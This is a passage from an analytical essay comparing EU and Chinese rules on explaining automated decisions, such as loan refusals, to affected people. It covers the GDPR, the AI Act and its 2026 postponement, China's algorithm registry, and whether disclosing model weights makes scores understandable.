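The draft probably never called for parameter disclosure, so this is probably not a retreat from it. A note in brackets explained the phrase as the prediction sought from the system or the factors involved in that prediction. The lender would have had to reveal that its loan model predicts repayment from income, missed payments and years at an address, but not the −0.9. Elsewhere in the draft, the group noted that training sets a neural network's parameters to values that are hard to connect with its results, so it evidently didn't expect the raw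 numbers to explain much. The EU's Digital Services Act later used "main parameters" in a similarly loose way, for the main criteria behind an online platform's recommendations.

The draft would have let the applicant send her request to the developer, the organisation using the system, or another company in the supply chain. She lost that choice, which would have been useful if a bank had bought its model and didn't understand it.

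The draft was also more demanding about comprehension. Under it, laypeople should be able to understand the causality of the decision-making process whenever a system has a significant impact on people's lives. The final text asks for a suitable explanation instead. The draft's principle of explicability also made no exception for opaque models. The group wrote that a system can't be trustworthy unless people can understand why it behaved as it did, and that this remained an open challenge for neural networks. Taken literally, these two statements would have ruled out neural networks. The exception in the final guidelines removes that problem but leaves the applicant worse off.

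### A developer's list of duties

The table below restates the guidelines and the checklist as a list of duties. "Firm" means that the group attached no condition such as "where possible", not that anyone can enforce the duty. Some of these duties fall to the deployer in practice, but the developer has to build the system so that the deployer can meet them.

| Duty | Firm or qualified? | In the loan case |
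|---|---|---|
| Document the data, training and testing, and log each decision | Firm | The lender can recover her inputs, the weights and the threshold |
| Tell people that an algorithm made or shaped the decision | Firm | The letter mentions the automated system |
| Explain the decision to the affected person | Qualified: "to the extent possible", and depending on the stakes | Letter B |
| Give the explanation in time and fit it to the listener | Firm if the system significantly affects people's lives | No exponential functions in the letter |
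| Explain why the organisation uses the system and how it shapes decisions | Firm | Why the threshold is 0.80 |
| State the system's purpose, criteria and limitations | Firm, though accuracy figures are only an example | What the score predicts and how often it is wrong |
| Try to use the simplest and most interpretable model | In the 2019 prototype; gone from the 2020 list | Keep the formula if the network is no better |
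| Offer other measures if nobody can explain the model | Qualified: "may be required" | Audit the network |
| Record trade-offs and the reasons for them | Firm | Why the lender gave up the formula |
| Make independent audit possible and provide redress | Firm where the system can harm individuals or affects their fundamental rights | Ms Weber can reverse the refusal |

Most of the firm duties concern records and general information, but the duty that matters most to the applicant, explaining the decision to her, is qualified.

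A developer who works only from the checklist could miss it. ALTAI's only two questions on explainability are whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to its users and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand. But the checklist distinguishes end-users from "subjects", the people whom the system's decisions affect. In a bank, the user may well be Ms Weber. The lender could train her thoroughly, answer yes to both questions and still send Letter A to applicants. Leaving subjects out of the questions was probably an oversight, because the text introducing them calls for explanations to the people affected. Developers should ask both questions about affected people as well.

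### AlgorithmWatch's criticism

AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated decision-making, responded to the draft in a paper written mainly by the philosopher Michele Loi. Its title, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (Loi, 2019), objects to the idea of trust. The draft didn't make clear who should trust whom, or whether the object of trust was the AI system or the people behind it. It also put transparency at the centre of trust, although trusting someone arguably means being willing to rely on them without checking what they do. Loi argues that most people who trust a system won't inspect it, so their trust is well placed only if a more competent and sceptical minority can inspect it for them.

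The objection to the word "trust" weakens the duties in the table less than it first appears to. The refused applicant wants to know whether the lender made a mistake, not whether to trust it, and the duty to explain would still apply if the group had never mentioned trust. The point about a competent minority is more important, because it means that a lender can't satisfy the guidelines by publishing material that only specialists understand unless some specialists have the time and motivation to read it. Auditors and debt advisers may help the applicant more than a longer disclosure would.

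Loi also complained that the draft gave no procedure for resolving conflicts between its principles. Keeping all the data that goes into a system may conflict with privacy, and revealing how a system works may conflict with trade secrets or help people game it. If developers took traceability and auditability seriously for every system, most current AI development would be a dead end, and companies would be unlikely to accept such a standard. The draft also suggested that people should ideally be able to opt out of being scored, but it did not explain who should bear the consequences if someone who opts out of credit scoring cannot get credit.

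The expert group doesn't seem to have replied to AlgorithmWatch directly, but some of its changes appear to address the criticism. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, notes that the final version goes further into how to reconcile competing ethical requirements. The exception for opaque models addresses the worry about a dead end. On scoring, the final guidelines recommend an opt-out where people can use it without detriment, and otherwise a way to challenge and correct the score. They also warn that transparency alone can't make scoring fair. The group still didn't provide any way to decide how much weight each principle should get, so two lenders could follow the same procedure for trade-offs and reach opposite conclusions about the neural network.

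### The GDPR and the right to explanation

When the guidelines came out, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had already applied for almost a year. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract. A lender that relies on this exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require the lender to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

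Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to have one's own decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that it doesn't. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. Articles 13 and 14 concern notices that a company gives when it obtains someone's data, usually before any decision exists, so these notices can only describe the system. Article 15 lets people request information later, but it uses almost the same words, and Wachter and her colleagues inferred that it has the same meaning. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding introductory text. Earlier drafts included such a right in the binding part, but the legislators left it out of the final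 version. On this reading, the lender would only have to describe its three inputs in general terms.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and should enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. A general description that doesn't help her do that is not meaningful. They thought it reasonable to call this a right to explanation, whatever the status of the recital.

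The two positions differ very little if the lender discloses the loan formula, which the applicant can check herself. They differ greatly for the neural network, because the lender could describe in general terms how it was trained and what kinds of data it uses without helping her learn about the missed payment. The second reading also fits better with the GDPR's right to contest a decision, and the CJEU has since moved decisively toward that reading in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

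The limit to "solely" automated decisions remains. The SCHUFA judgment relaxed this limit for scores that play a determining role, but a bank can still argue that its loan officers actually weigh other evidence alongside the score.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, splits the task of explaining between two organisations, one of which is the developer, or "provider". The Act sets the heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk areas such as recruitment, access to public benefits and creditworthiness assessments.

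Article 13 concerns what the developer owes the deployer. The developer must design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions that cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose and its level of accuracy;
- known circumstances in which it may create risks;
- where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output;
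- what the deployer needs for human oversight.

The affected person receives nothing under Article 13, so it helps her only indirectly. A bank can't write Letter B if it doesn't understand the system it bought, and Article 13 should give it some of the material it needs. But the words "where applicable" are a weakness, because they leave room for a developer to sell a system with little or no ability to explain its outputs.

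Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

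This right is wider than the GDPR's in that it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. A loan officer who considers the score together with other evidence is still deciding on the basis of the output. Article 86 also lacks the guidelines' exception for cases where an explanation isn't possible. But its wording is loose enough that a lender might say only that the score played a decisive role and that the main elements were income, payment history and time at her address. That is barely better than Letter A. To be "meaningful" in Selbst and Powles's sense, the explanation would have to name the missed payment. Article 86 also applies only so far as other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

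Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system, some traditional methods, such as logistic regression, seem to fall outside the definition. The three-input loan formula is a logistic regression, so its lender might argue that the Act doesn't cover it, an argument that a competitor using a neural network couldn't make.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The reason given in its preamble is that delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July and leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from special provisions such as those on using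 sensitive data to detect bias (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* against assuming a blanket extension. A company has to check its role, the provision and the date for each obligation.

| Rule | Who owes information to whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Deployer to affected person | Applies |
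| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | Not expressly postponed, but doubtful in practice |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a postponement of the AI Act's high-risk regime. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) correctly states that the Act's transparency obligations apply from 2 August 2026, but these are separate from Article 13. They include duties such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and they don't require a lender to explain why it refused a loan.

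It is less clear whether Article 86 can be relied on yet, but the case against is stronger. The right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. Until December 2027, a lender can therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk. The opposing argument is that Article 86 belongs to a later chapter, outside the postponed sections, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. The legislators could have named it if they had wanted to postpone it.

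Article 111 also limits how the Act applies to older systems. The Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if the design changes significantly afterwards, and this condition applies to every scoring system in use today. A refused applicant can still cite Article 86 in a letter, and a court might someday agree with her, but she would be unwise to rely on it.

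This rule will still matter after 2027. According to Cuatrecasas, a developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2028 and still have no right to the information in Article 13. Banks that want to explain their decisions should ask for that information in the purchase contract.

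*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Euronews, 2025) reports a warning that Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, gave when the Commission proposed the delay. He said a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge or consent. The worry about bias is reasonable, since the postponed sections also contain the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight. The worry about knowledge is less convincing for solely automated refusals, because the GDPR still requires the lender to disclose them. It is more convincing when a human signs off on the score, because the AI Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them has also moved to 2027.

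Loan applicants can also use the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which was due to apply through national laws from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. She can also give her own view and request a review. Because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, the lender still has these duties when an officer signs the refusal. The directive doesn't cover job applicants or benefit claimants, who for now depend mainly on the GDPR and whatever their national law adds.

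## What Chinese rules and proposals ask developers to disclose

If the lender did business in China, it would have to decide separately what to tell the applicant, the public and the regulator. Under Chinese rules, the regulator generally gets the most detail and the public gets a short summary. The applicant can ask why the lender refused her, but the law doesn't specify what a sufficient answer must contain. Several of the documents mention parameters, usually as something a company may protect or must keep on file.

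### The 2018 White Paper and Tencent's principles

In 2018 more than 30 academic and industry organisations produced a White Paper on AI standardisation under the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute. Its principle of transparency, translated in DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018), is that people should know "how and why AI makes a specific decision". The White Paper makes no exception for opaque models. Its example is a neural network, and it says one needs to know why the network produces a particular output.

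The White Paper treats transparency as part of a principle of liability, because understanding a decision helps to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. It doesn't specify who should receive the explanation. So although the requirement sounds more demanding than the final EU guidelines, which accept that some models can't be explained, a court or an investigator could have all the knowledge needed to establish responsibility while the refused applicant had none.

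The White Paper also says that companies can still use intellectual property rights or trade secrets to protect their "core parameters". It doesn't define the term, which might mean a model's weights, such as the −0.9 for a missed payment, or any commercially sensitive figure, such as the threshold of 0.80. The lender could send Letter B and still keep either one secret. Secrecy is a bigger problem with a neural network, because outsiders who can't examine the model have to take the company's word for the reason. The White Paper acknowledges that AI companies had not yet balanced trade secrets against transparency, but it doesn't propose a way to do so.

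Tencent, the company behind WeChat, took a clearer position in *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a set of slides from Tencent Research Institute. The company promises to explain decisions "where appropriate" rather than disclose "the complete detailed algorithm". It says the amount of information should depend on the audience and its technical literacy, and on intellectual property, privacy and safety. It also says people should be able to challenge decisions and get a remedy for harm.

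Tencent's preference is probably right for the refused applicant, because a reason she can dispute is more useful to her than code she can't read. The words "where appropriate" are a weakness, because they let the company decide when to give an explanation. The principles are also voluntary, so nobody can hold the company to them.

### Texts that ask for parameters

The clearest requirement to disclose parameters concerns investment. It is in the *Guiding Opinions on Regulating the Asset Management Business of Financial Institutions* (2018), which the People's Bank of China issued jointly with the banking and insurance regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration. The regulators had added rules on robo-advisers, which are programs that recommend or manage investments, in the consultation draft of late 2017. Wang Yajuan (2017), in *资管新时代下的智能投顾发展前景研判*, a report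 for the state-owned bank ICBC, described these rules as the first explicit provisions on how such services should be defined, licensed and disclosed.

Under Article 23 of the final opinions, a financial institution that uses AI in asset management must report the model's main parameters and main asset-allocation logic to the financial regulator. It must also warn investors about the algorithm's inherent defects and the risks of using it, but it need not give them the parameters.

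The opinions don't define "main parameters". Since the phrase appears next to "main logic", it more likely refers to settings, such as the maximum share of stocks in a cautious customer's portfolio, than to every weight in a model. The rule also doesn't cover the loan applicant, because asset management means investing clients' money for them.

The legal scholars Xing Huiqiang and Yin Danni (2019), in *智能投顾信息披露法律制度的构建*, propose a longer list of disclosures for robo-advisers: an explanation of the algorithm, conflicts of interest, fees, the collection and use of information, major changes to the service and compliance reviews. An investor might well care more about the conflicts of interest than about the algorithm. If a robo-adviser favours funds that pay its owner a commission, its weights could show that it favours them without showing why.

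Lending is closer to the subject of the People's Bank of China's *人工智能算法金融应用评价规范* (2021), an industry standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance. It is written for financial institutions, algorithm suppliers and outside assessors. An assessor reads the documentation, interviews staff, inspects logs and parameter settings, and looks at the code and training data. For parameters, the institution should:

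- define every parameter clearly in the program files;
- save a record of how the parameters changed during training;
- keep each model in a repository where staff can look up its parameters, its inputs, who built it and when;
- keep old versions after an upgrade.

An assessor could use these records to find the three weights the loan model used on the day of the refusal. The standard does not require the lender to show the weights to the applicant or publish them, and the central bank covers disclosure in a separate guide.

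The standard also covers explanation methods, and it treats simple and complex models differently. A regression model like the loan formula should come with statistics such as its coefficients and t-values, which indicate how strongly the data support each coefficient. A lender that used the neural network would have to justify needing it. Lending presumably counts as a use that involves funds, so the lender's system would also have to support at least three of six general explanation methods and at least two of three methods based on examples.

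Counterfactual explanation is an example-based method. To test such an explanation, the assessor reverses an input and checks whether the result reverses too. The loan applicant's missed payment passes this test because she would have got the loan without it. The test works less well for income, which has no opposite.

Developers must define inputs in line with business logic, and in uses involving funds they may not create complicated inputs with no business meaning. But the central bank exempts deep learning and ensembles, which combine many models, from all the requirements for this preparatory stage, which seems backwards. The lender would have to justify "years at address" as an input to its three-line formula, while a competitor could feed 100 inputs into a neural network without meeting the same requirement.

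### What a person can ask for

The applicant's main right comes from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which Wang Menglu (2024) explains in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*. The law defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse and evaluate things such as a person's habits, health or credit status and to make decisions. Article 24 requires an organisation that does this to make its decision-making transparent and the results fair. If a decision significantly affects a person's rights and interests, she can ask for an explanation. She can also object to a decision made solely by automated means.

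The word "solely" limits only the right to object, so a loan officer's signature shouldn't defeat the applicant's request for an explanation. The lender could still argue that its program only produced a score and didn't "make" the decision. The larger problem is that Article 24 doesn't specify what the explanation has to contain. Letter B would surely satisfy it, but the lender could send Letter A first and wait to see whether anyone complained.

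Online services have a second set of rules, the provisions on algorithmic recommendations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with three other departments at the end of 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. They cover services that rank, filter, recommend or generate content, and systems that schedule work, such as those that assign orders to delivery riders. Four of the articles concern disclosure:

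- Article 12 encourages companies to make their rules for searching, ranking and recommending more transparent.
- Article 16 requires them to tell users clearly that an algorithm is at work and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism.
- Article 17 requires them to explain themselves, and take responsibility, when an algorithm has a significant impact on a user's rights and interests.
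- Article 24 requires some of them to file information with the regulator.

Article 12 is worded more weakly than the requirement Wang Menglu describes. The legal scholar An Jincheng (安晋城), in *算法透明层次论* (2023), quotes the text, which begins with the word for "encourage". He adds that the consultation draft was mandatory and that the legislators apparently reconsidered.

None of the four articles mentions weights. The two sets of rules carry very different penalties. A company that breaks the transparency provisions on recommendations and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is very small for a large platform. For serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law, the maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

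### The algorithm registry and the Weibo filing

The filing duty in Article 24 of the recommendation rules applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so it probably wouldn't cover a loan-scoring model. Chinese scholars often call the scheme "algorithm parameter filing", which is misleading because Wang Menglu's list of the required items does not include parameters. The list includes the company's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content the company proposes to display to the public.

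The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most of the public versions were a single page of short answers. Their example is the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, which ranks the topics attracting the most attention. According to the filing, the algorithm adds up three figures and multiplies the total by a coefficient:

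hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

This shows readers that a topic can rank highly through searches alone, even if few people discuss it, since the three figures are added. The coefficient applies to the whole total, so a low one lowers a topic's rank no matter how many people search for it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much is missing. Suppose a celebrity wedding has figures of 6 million for search, 1 million for discussion and 1 million for dissemination, which total 8 million. A factory fire has figures of 2 million, 3 million and 2 million, which total 7 million.

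| Assumption | Wedding | Fire | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coefficients are 1.0 | 8.0 million | 7.0 million | Wedding |
| The fire's coefficient is 1.2 | 8.0 million | 8.4 million | Fire |
| Both coefficients are 1.0, but Weibo counts people instead of searches, and each person who looked up the wedding searched twice | 5.0 million | 7.0 million | Fire |

All three rows are consistent with the filing. A reader doesn't know how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period it does so, or how it calculates the coefficient. The formula also doesn't show whether Weibo discounts fake accounts or whether its staff can add and remove topics by hand. So someone who suspects that Weibo has suppressed the news of the fire can't use the filing to check.

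Sheehan and Du remark that an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the description. The lender could write an equally accurate one: "We add an income score, a payment-history score and a residence score, and compare the total with a threshold." The refused applicant would learn nothing about her own case from this description, just as she would learn nothing about it from Letter A.

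Companies disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Sheehan and Du studied the registry's user manual, which includes screenshots of pages that the public can't see. On one page, companies enter the name and source of each training dataset and whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. Another page has a place to upload a security self-assessment. The manual also shows headings for the algorithm's strategy and its risks. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code, contrary to what some observers had assumed.

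Sheehan and Du interpreted the dataset list as compulsory. An, who registered an account and logged in, found that information about the company and the basic properties of the algorithm was mandatory, but the fields for the model and its training data were marked optional, and a company could leave them blank without affecting its filing. He says he last visited the site on 5 December 2022, four days before Sheehan and Du published their article, so a change in the rules is unlikely to explain the difference. An's account is more convincing on this point because he saw the live form. The CAC may therefore know less about the registered models than the manual suggests.

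The CAC may also have trouble using the information it gets. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to rely on metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Even so, Sheehan and Du think the registry gives officials a basic picture of which algorithms matter and lets them see where to demand more information. That is a sensible use for the registry, but it doesn't give any particular user a reason for what happened to him.

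Public pressure has sometimes led companies to disclose information that the law didn't require. After reports that Meituan's delivery-time algorithm was pressuring its riders and endangering traffic safety, the company disclosed information about the algorithm and changed it. An thinks it would have been hard to hold Meituan legally liable, and that concern for its reputation achieved what a lawsuit probably couldn't. ByteDance similarly had one of its algorithm architects explain to the public how its news app Toutiao makes recommendations. Such disclosures depend on a company having a public image to protect and on journalists taking an interest, so one refused loan is unlikely to prompt a disclosure.

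### The scholars' draft and the 2026 ethics rules

In March 2024, a group of legal scholars and an engineer published a proposal for a general AI law, available in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The draft has no legal force, but it shows what some Chinese specialists thought was missing.

Article 6 would require developers, providers and users of AI to explain its basic information, purpose and main operating mechanisms "in an appropriate manner". Article 33 lists what a provider would have to tell users, including the system's limitations, potential risks and possible impact on their rights, and the remedies they have. If an AI system may significantly affect someone's legitimate rights and interests, Article 35 would let them ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and have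 the decision made again with human participation.

Article 35 would improve on Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law by covering organisations as well as individuals, so a small company that was refused a loan could use it too. It would also give the applicant a new decision, whereas Article 24 only lets her object to the old one. But while Article 33 obliges developers to help providers give users general information, Article 35 doesn't oblige them to help explain a particular decision. A bank that bought its scoring model might therefore be able to describe the system but not tell the applicant why it refused her. None of the three articles mentions parameters, and Zhang and colleagues would protect algorithms and trade secrets elsewhere in the draft.

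China's newest rules instead have an ethics committee consider the questions before a project begins. On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research and development. They apply to AI work that may pose ethical risks, such as risks to human dignity, public order, or life and health. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation.

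Article 15 lists what the committee has to examine. Under transparency and explainability, the committee checks whether the developer has reasonably disclosed the system's purpose, operational logic, interaction methods and potential risks, and whether the developer uses effective technical means to make the system more explainable. Under another item, the committee checks whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace what happened at each stage.

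The committee answers these questions using an application and an assessment of the ethical risks. The application describes the algorithm's mechanisms and principles, the data sources, the testing methods and the people the system is meant for. Article 12 lists these materials and doesn't mention parameters. The committee usually belongs to the organisation whose project it reviews, although some high-risk projects also go to outside experts.

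Article 15 is useful because it makes developers think about explanations while they can still choose a different model. But it doesn't say who should receive the disclosures, so a committee could approve a system whose developer had explained it only to business customers. The measures are more specific about the developer's right to reasons. If the committee rejects a project, it must state why or suggest changes, and the developer has three working days to appeal. A borrower who is refused a loan would also benefit from reasons or suggested changes, and a chance to appeal.

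The table shows who receives information under each document and whether it includes parameters.

| Document | Who receives information | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper, 2018 | Not specified | Companies may protect "core parameters" |
| Asset-management opinions, 2018 | Regulator; investors get a warning | Main parameters reported to the regulator |
| Tencent's principles, 2020 | Depends on the audience | An explanation instead of the full algorithm |
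| Central bank's evaluation standard, 2021 | Assessors | Defined, recorded and open to inspection |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Affected person, on request | Not mentioned |
| Recommendation rules, 2022 | Users, the public and the regulator | Not mentioned; model details optional in the registry |
| Scholars' draft, 2024 | Users and affected persons | Not mentioned in Articles 6, 33 and 35 |
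| Ethics-review measures, 2026 | Ethics committee; otherwise not specified | Not mentioned in Articles 12 and 15 |

### Is transparency worth requiring?

Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the law should require transparency at all. In *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019), Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟) argues that transparency is often neither feasible nor necessary. He defines algorithmic transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose information such as source code, input data and outputs before any harm occurs.

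Shen also questions whether disclosure is feasible, because it can conflict with national security, public order and private rights. If an airport published its method for choosing passengers for extra screening, terrorists could plan around it. Google was once open about how its PageRank algorithm ordered search results, but low-quality and malicious websites used the information to raise their rankings. Google then became more secretive, and he thinks its users got better results. In lending, disclosure can expose other people's data and the lender's trade secrets.

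His argument that disclosure is unnecessary is more original. He argues that disclosing an algorithm isn't the same as making it knowable. Judges and ordinary people can't read code, and even experts may be unable to predict how many interacting modules will behave. Some machine-learning systems keep changing, so a disclosed version is soon out of date. A company can also bury the important facts under many irrelevant ones.

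People can miss a fault even in an algorithm they can read. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could inspect. A person also can't tell from a published rule whether the organisation followed it in her case. Shen concludes that transparency sometimes helps, but that the law should concentrate on holding people responsible for what their algorithms do.

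Much of this is persuasive against publishing code but less so against giving reasons. Letter B contains no code, wouldn't help a terrorist and fits on one page. The point about constantly changing systems also doesn't apply to every model, since a lender can leave a model's weights fixed for months and keep a copy of each version.

Shen's preference for accountability after the event also depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong. His main example is file-sharing software, where film and music companies could see that people were copying their work, and courts could assign liability without studying the technology. A refused applicant has no reason to sue unless somebody tells her about the missed payment. He accepts that disclosure can help people question a decision afterwards, but he gives this little weight when he compares the costs.

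An replies that critics like Shen treat transparency only as a tool, and a tool can always be replaced by another that does the same job. He thinks transparency also has value of its own. It lets people understand the systems they deal with, make rational choices and keep their dignity, and it makes those who control algorithms behave better because they know others are watching. In one of his examples, a borrower doesn't know how a bank's algorithm judges him and gets no feedback after a refusal, so he can't adjust his behaviour and gradually loses any sense of taking part in the decision.

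From this he develops three levels of legal duty. The duty should be soft where transparency is mainly a means to another end, or conflicts with strong commercial interests. Companies should prefer understandable models and publish their source code, or explain why they haven't. Where transparency matters for its own sake but depends on the technology, the law should be strict about procedure and flexible about content. He includes the right to an explanation at this level, along with registry filings, impact assessments and audits. The duty to tell people that an algorithm is making the decision should be rigid, because it requires no special technology. If a public office failed to tell them, the person affected could have the decision revoked.

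An models the right to an explanation on company law, which lets a shareholder ask to see the accounts and gives the company 15 days to agree or explain its refusal. A loan applicant would state in writing what she wanted explained. The lender could decline to explain how its model works overall if it had good grounds, but in principle it would have to answer "Why did I get this result?" and "What could I change to get a different one?", and it should do so with a counterfactual explanation.

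This is the most practical proposal in the Chinese debate, and it would fill much of the gap in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. The distinction it rests on is less convincing. In An's view, finding evidence of wrongdoing uses transparency as a tool, and so deserves weaker protection than dignity or trust. But a loan applicant with a clerical error on her file may care much more about getting the loan than about feeling respected, and it would be odd if the law protected her less for that reason.

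An's procedure also leaves the lender in control of the evidence. The lender must tell her that the missed payment decided her case, but it may withhold the model needed to check this. If she doubts the answer, An would let her go to court, which would then need some way to examine the model.

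## Whether disclosing inputs and parameters suffices

Giving the refused applicant the loan formula, the threshold and the data on her file is almost enough, but mainly because the model is simple. Each weight affects every applicant's score in the same direction, and anyone with a calculator can redo the sum. Disclosure achieves much less with models that lack these two features, and even with the loan model it doesn't answer every question she could reasonably ask.

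### What three weights tell the applicant

With full disclosure, she can check her score of 0.69, notice a recorded missed payment that never happened, and work out what income would have been enough. Letter B gives her the same reason for the refusal, but she has to take the lender's word for it. If she has the formula, she only has to trust that the lender really used it.

The loan applicant also has to be able to read the formula, which is harder than it looks. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan on small models with two inputs. Participants saw a model's weights, one case and its output, and then a change to one of the inputs. They had to say which way the output would move and by roughly how much. Half of the models were logistic regressions, like the loan formula, and the other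 half were straight-line approximations of the same models. Participants mostly got the straight-line versions right. But when asked how far a logistic model's output would move, they most often answered "don't know", wrong answers came next, and only a few were right. The applicant's task is easier in that she would have the whole formula, while the participants weren't told what kind of model they were looking at, but unlike them she probably doesn't work in AI.

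The difficulty comes from the step that turns z into a probability. A missed payment always takes 0.9 off z, but its effect on the probability depends on what z was before. It lowered this applicant's probability by about 16 percentage points, from 0.85. An applicant with an income of 60,000 euros and the same two years at her address would drop only from 0.96 to 0.91 and would still get the loan. So an applicant who sees "−0.9" on the disclosure sheet can tell that a missed payment lowers her probability, but not by how much.

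Dervovic and colleagues recommend replacing the curve with a straight line. In the loan model, a missed payment would then lower nearly everyone's probability by about 17 points. But this slightly different model can change who gets a loan. An applicant with a z of 1.45 has a probability of 0.81 under the original formula and gets the loan. With the straight line, her probability is 0.78, so the lender would have to lower its threshold to avoid refusing her.

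For a yes-or-no decision, the lender could instead leave out the probability. Multiplying everything by 100 turns the model into a table of points: 5 for each thousand euros of income, 10 for each year at the address, and minus 90 for each missed payment, with a pass mark of 138.6. The applicant has 80 points. The table produces the same decisions as the original model without using the exponential function.

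SCHUFA, the German credit agency, has adopted a system like this. Its new score reduces more than 250 possible factors to twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points (PPC Land, *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*). SCHUFA introduced the score in March 2026, and consumers can see the criteria and calculate it themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). One criterion is how long a person has lived at their current address (Hallo Wochenende), which is also an input to the loan model.

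This is about as much parameter disclosure as a consumer could hope for, and people still complain that they don't understand their scores. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), examined complaints that reached advice centres between March and May 2026. One man with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts couldn't see why he had only 695 points. Someone asked, "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" A 22-year-old objected that the system treated ordinary facts about being young as risks. Others had lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or electricity supplier.

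Some of these complaints concern poor service. Some people who wrote to SCHUFA got no reply, and others asked about their own score but got a general description of the method. One man had to pay for an official certificate to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address. vzbv warns that these cases don't show how common such problems are, because the advice centres pick out particularly striking ones. Still, a table of points can't answer the question about the flat. It shows him how many points his address is worth, and knowing the number may irritate him.

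To answer him, SCHUFA would need evidence that people who have moved recently repay less often than otherwise similar people who haven't. It would also need an argument that it is fair to count a recent move against someone who moved for a job. The lender would need the same evidence and argument for the weight it gives to years at an address.

### Two applicants with the same weights

Suppose the lender also uses a tiny neural network to compare the monthly income that applicants declare with the income it observes in their bank accounts. Declared income is x1 and observed income is x2, both in thousands of euros:

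gap = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

The function relu leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. At least one of the two terms is therefore always 0, so the network computes the size of the difference, |x1 − x2|. It flags an application for review if this difference is above 0.5, which represents 500 euros.

Anna declares 3,000 euros and the lender observes 2,000. Ben declares 2,000 and the lender observes 3,000.

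| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Declared income, x1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Observed income, x2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
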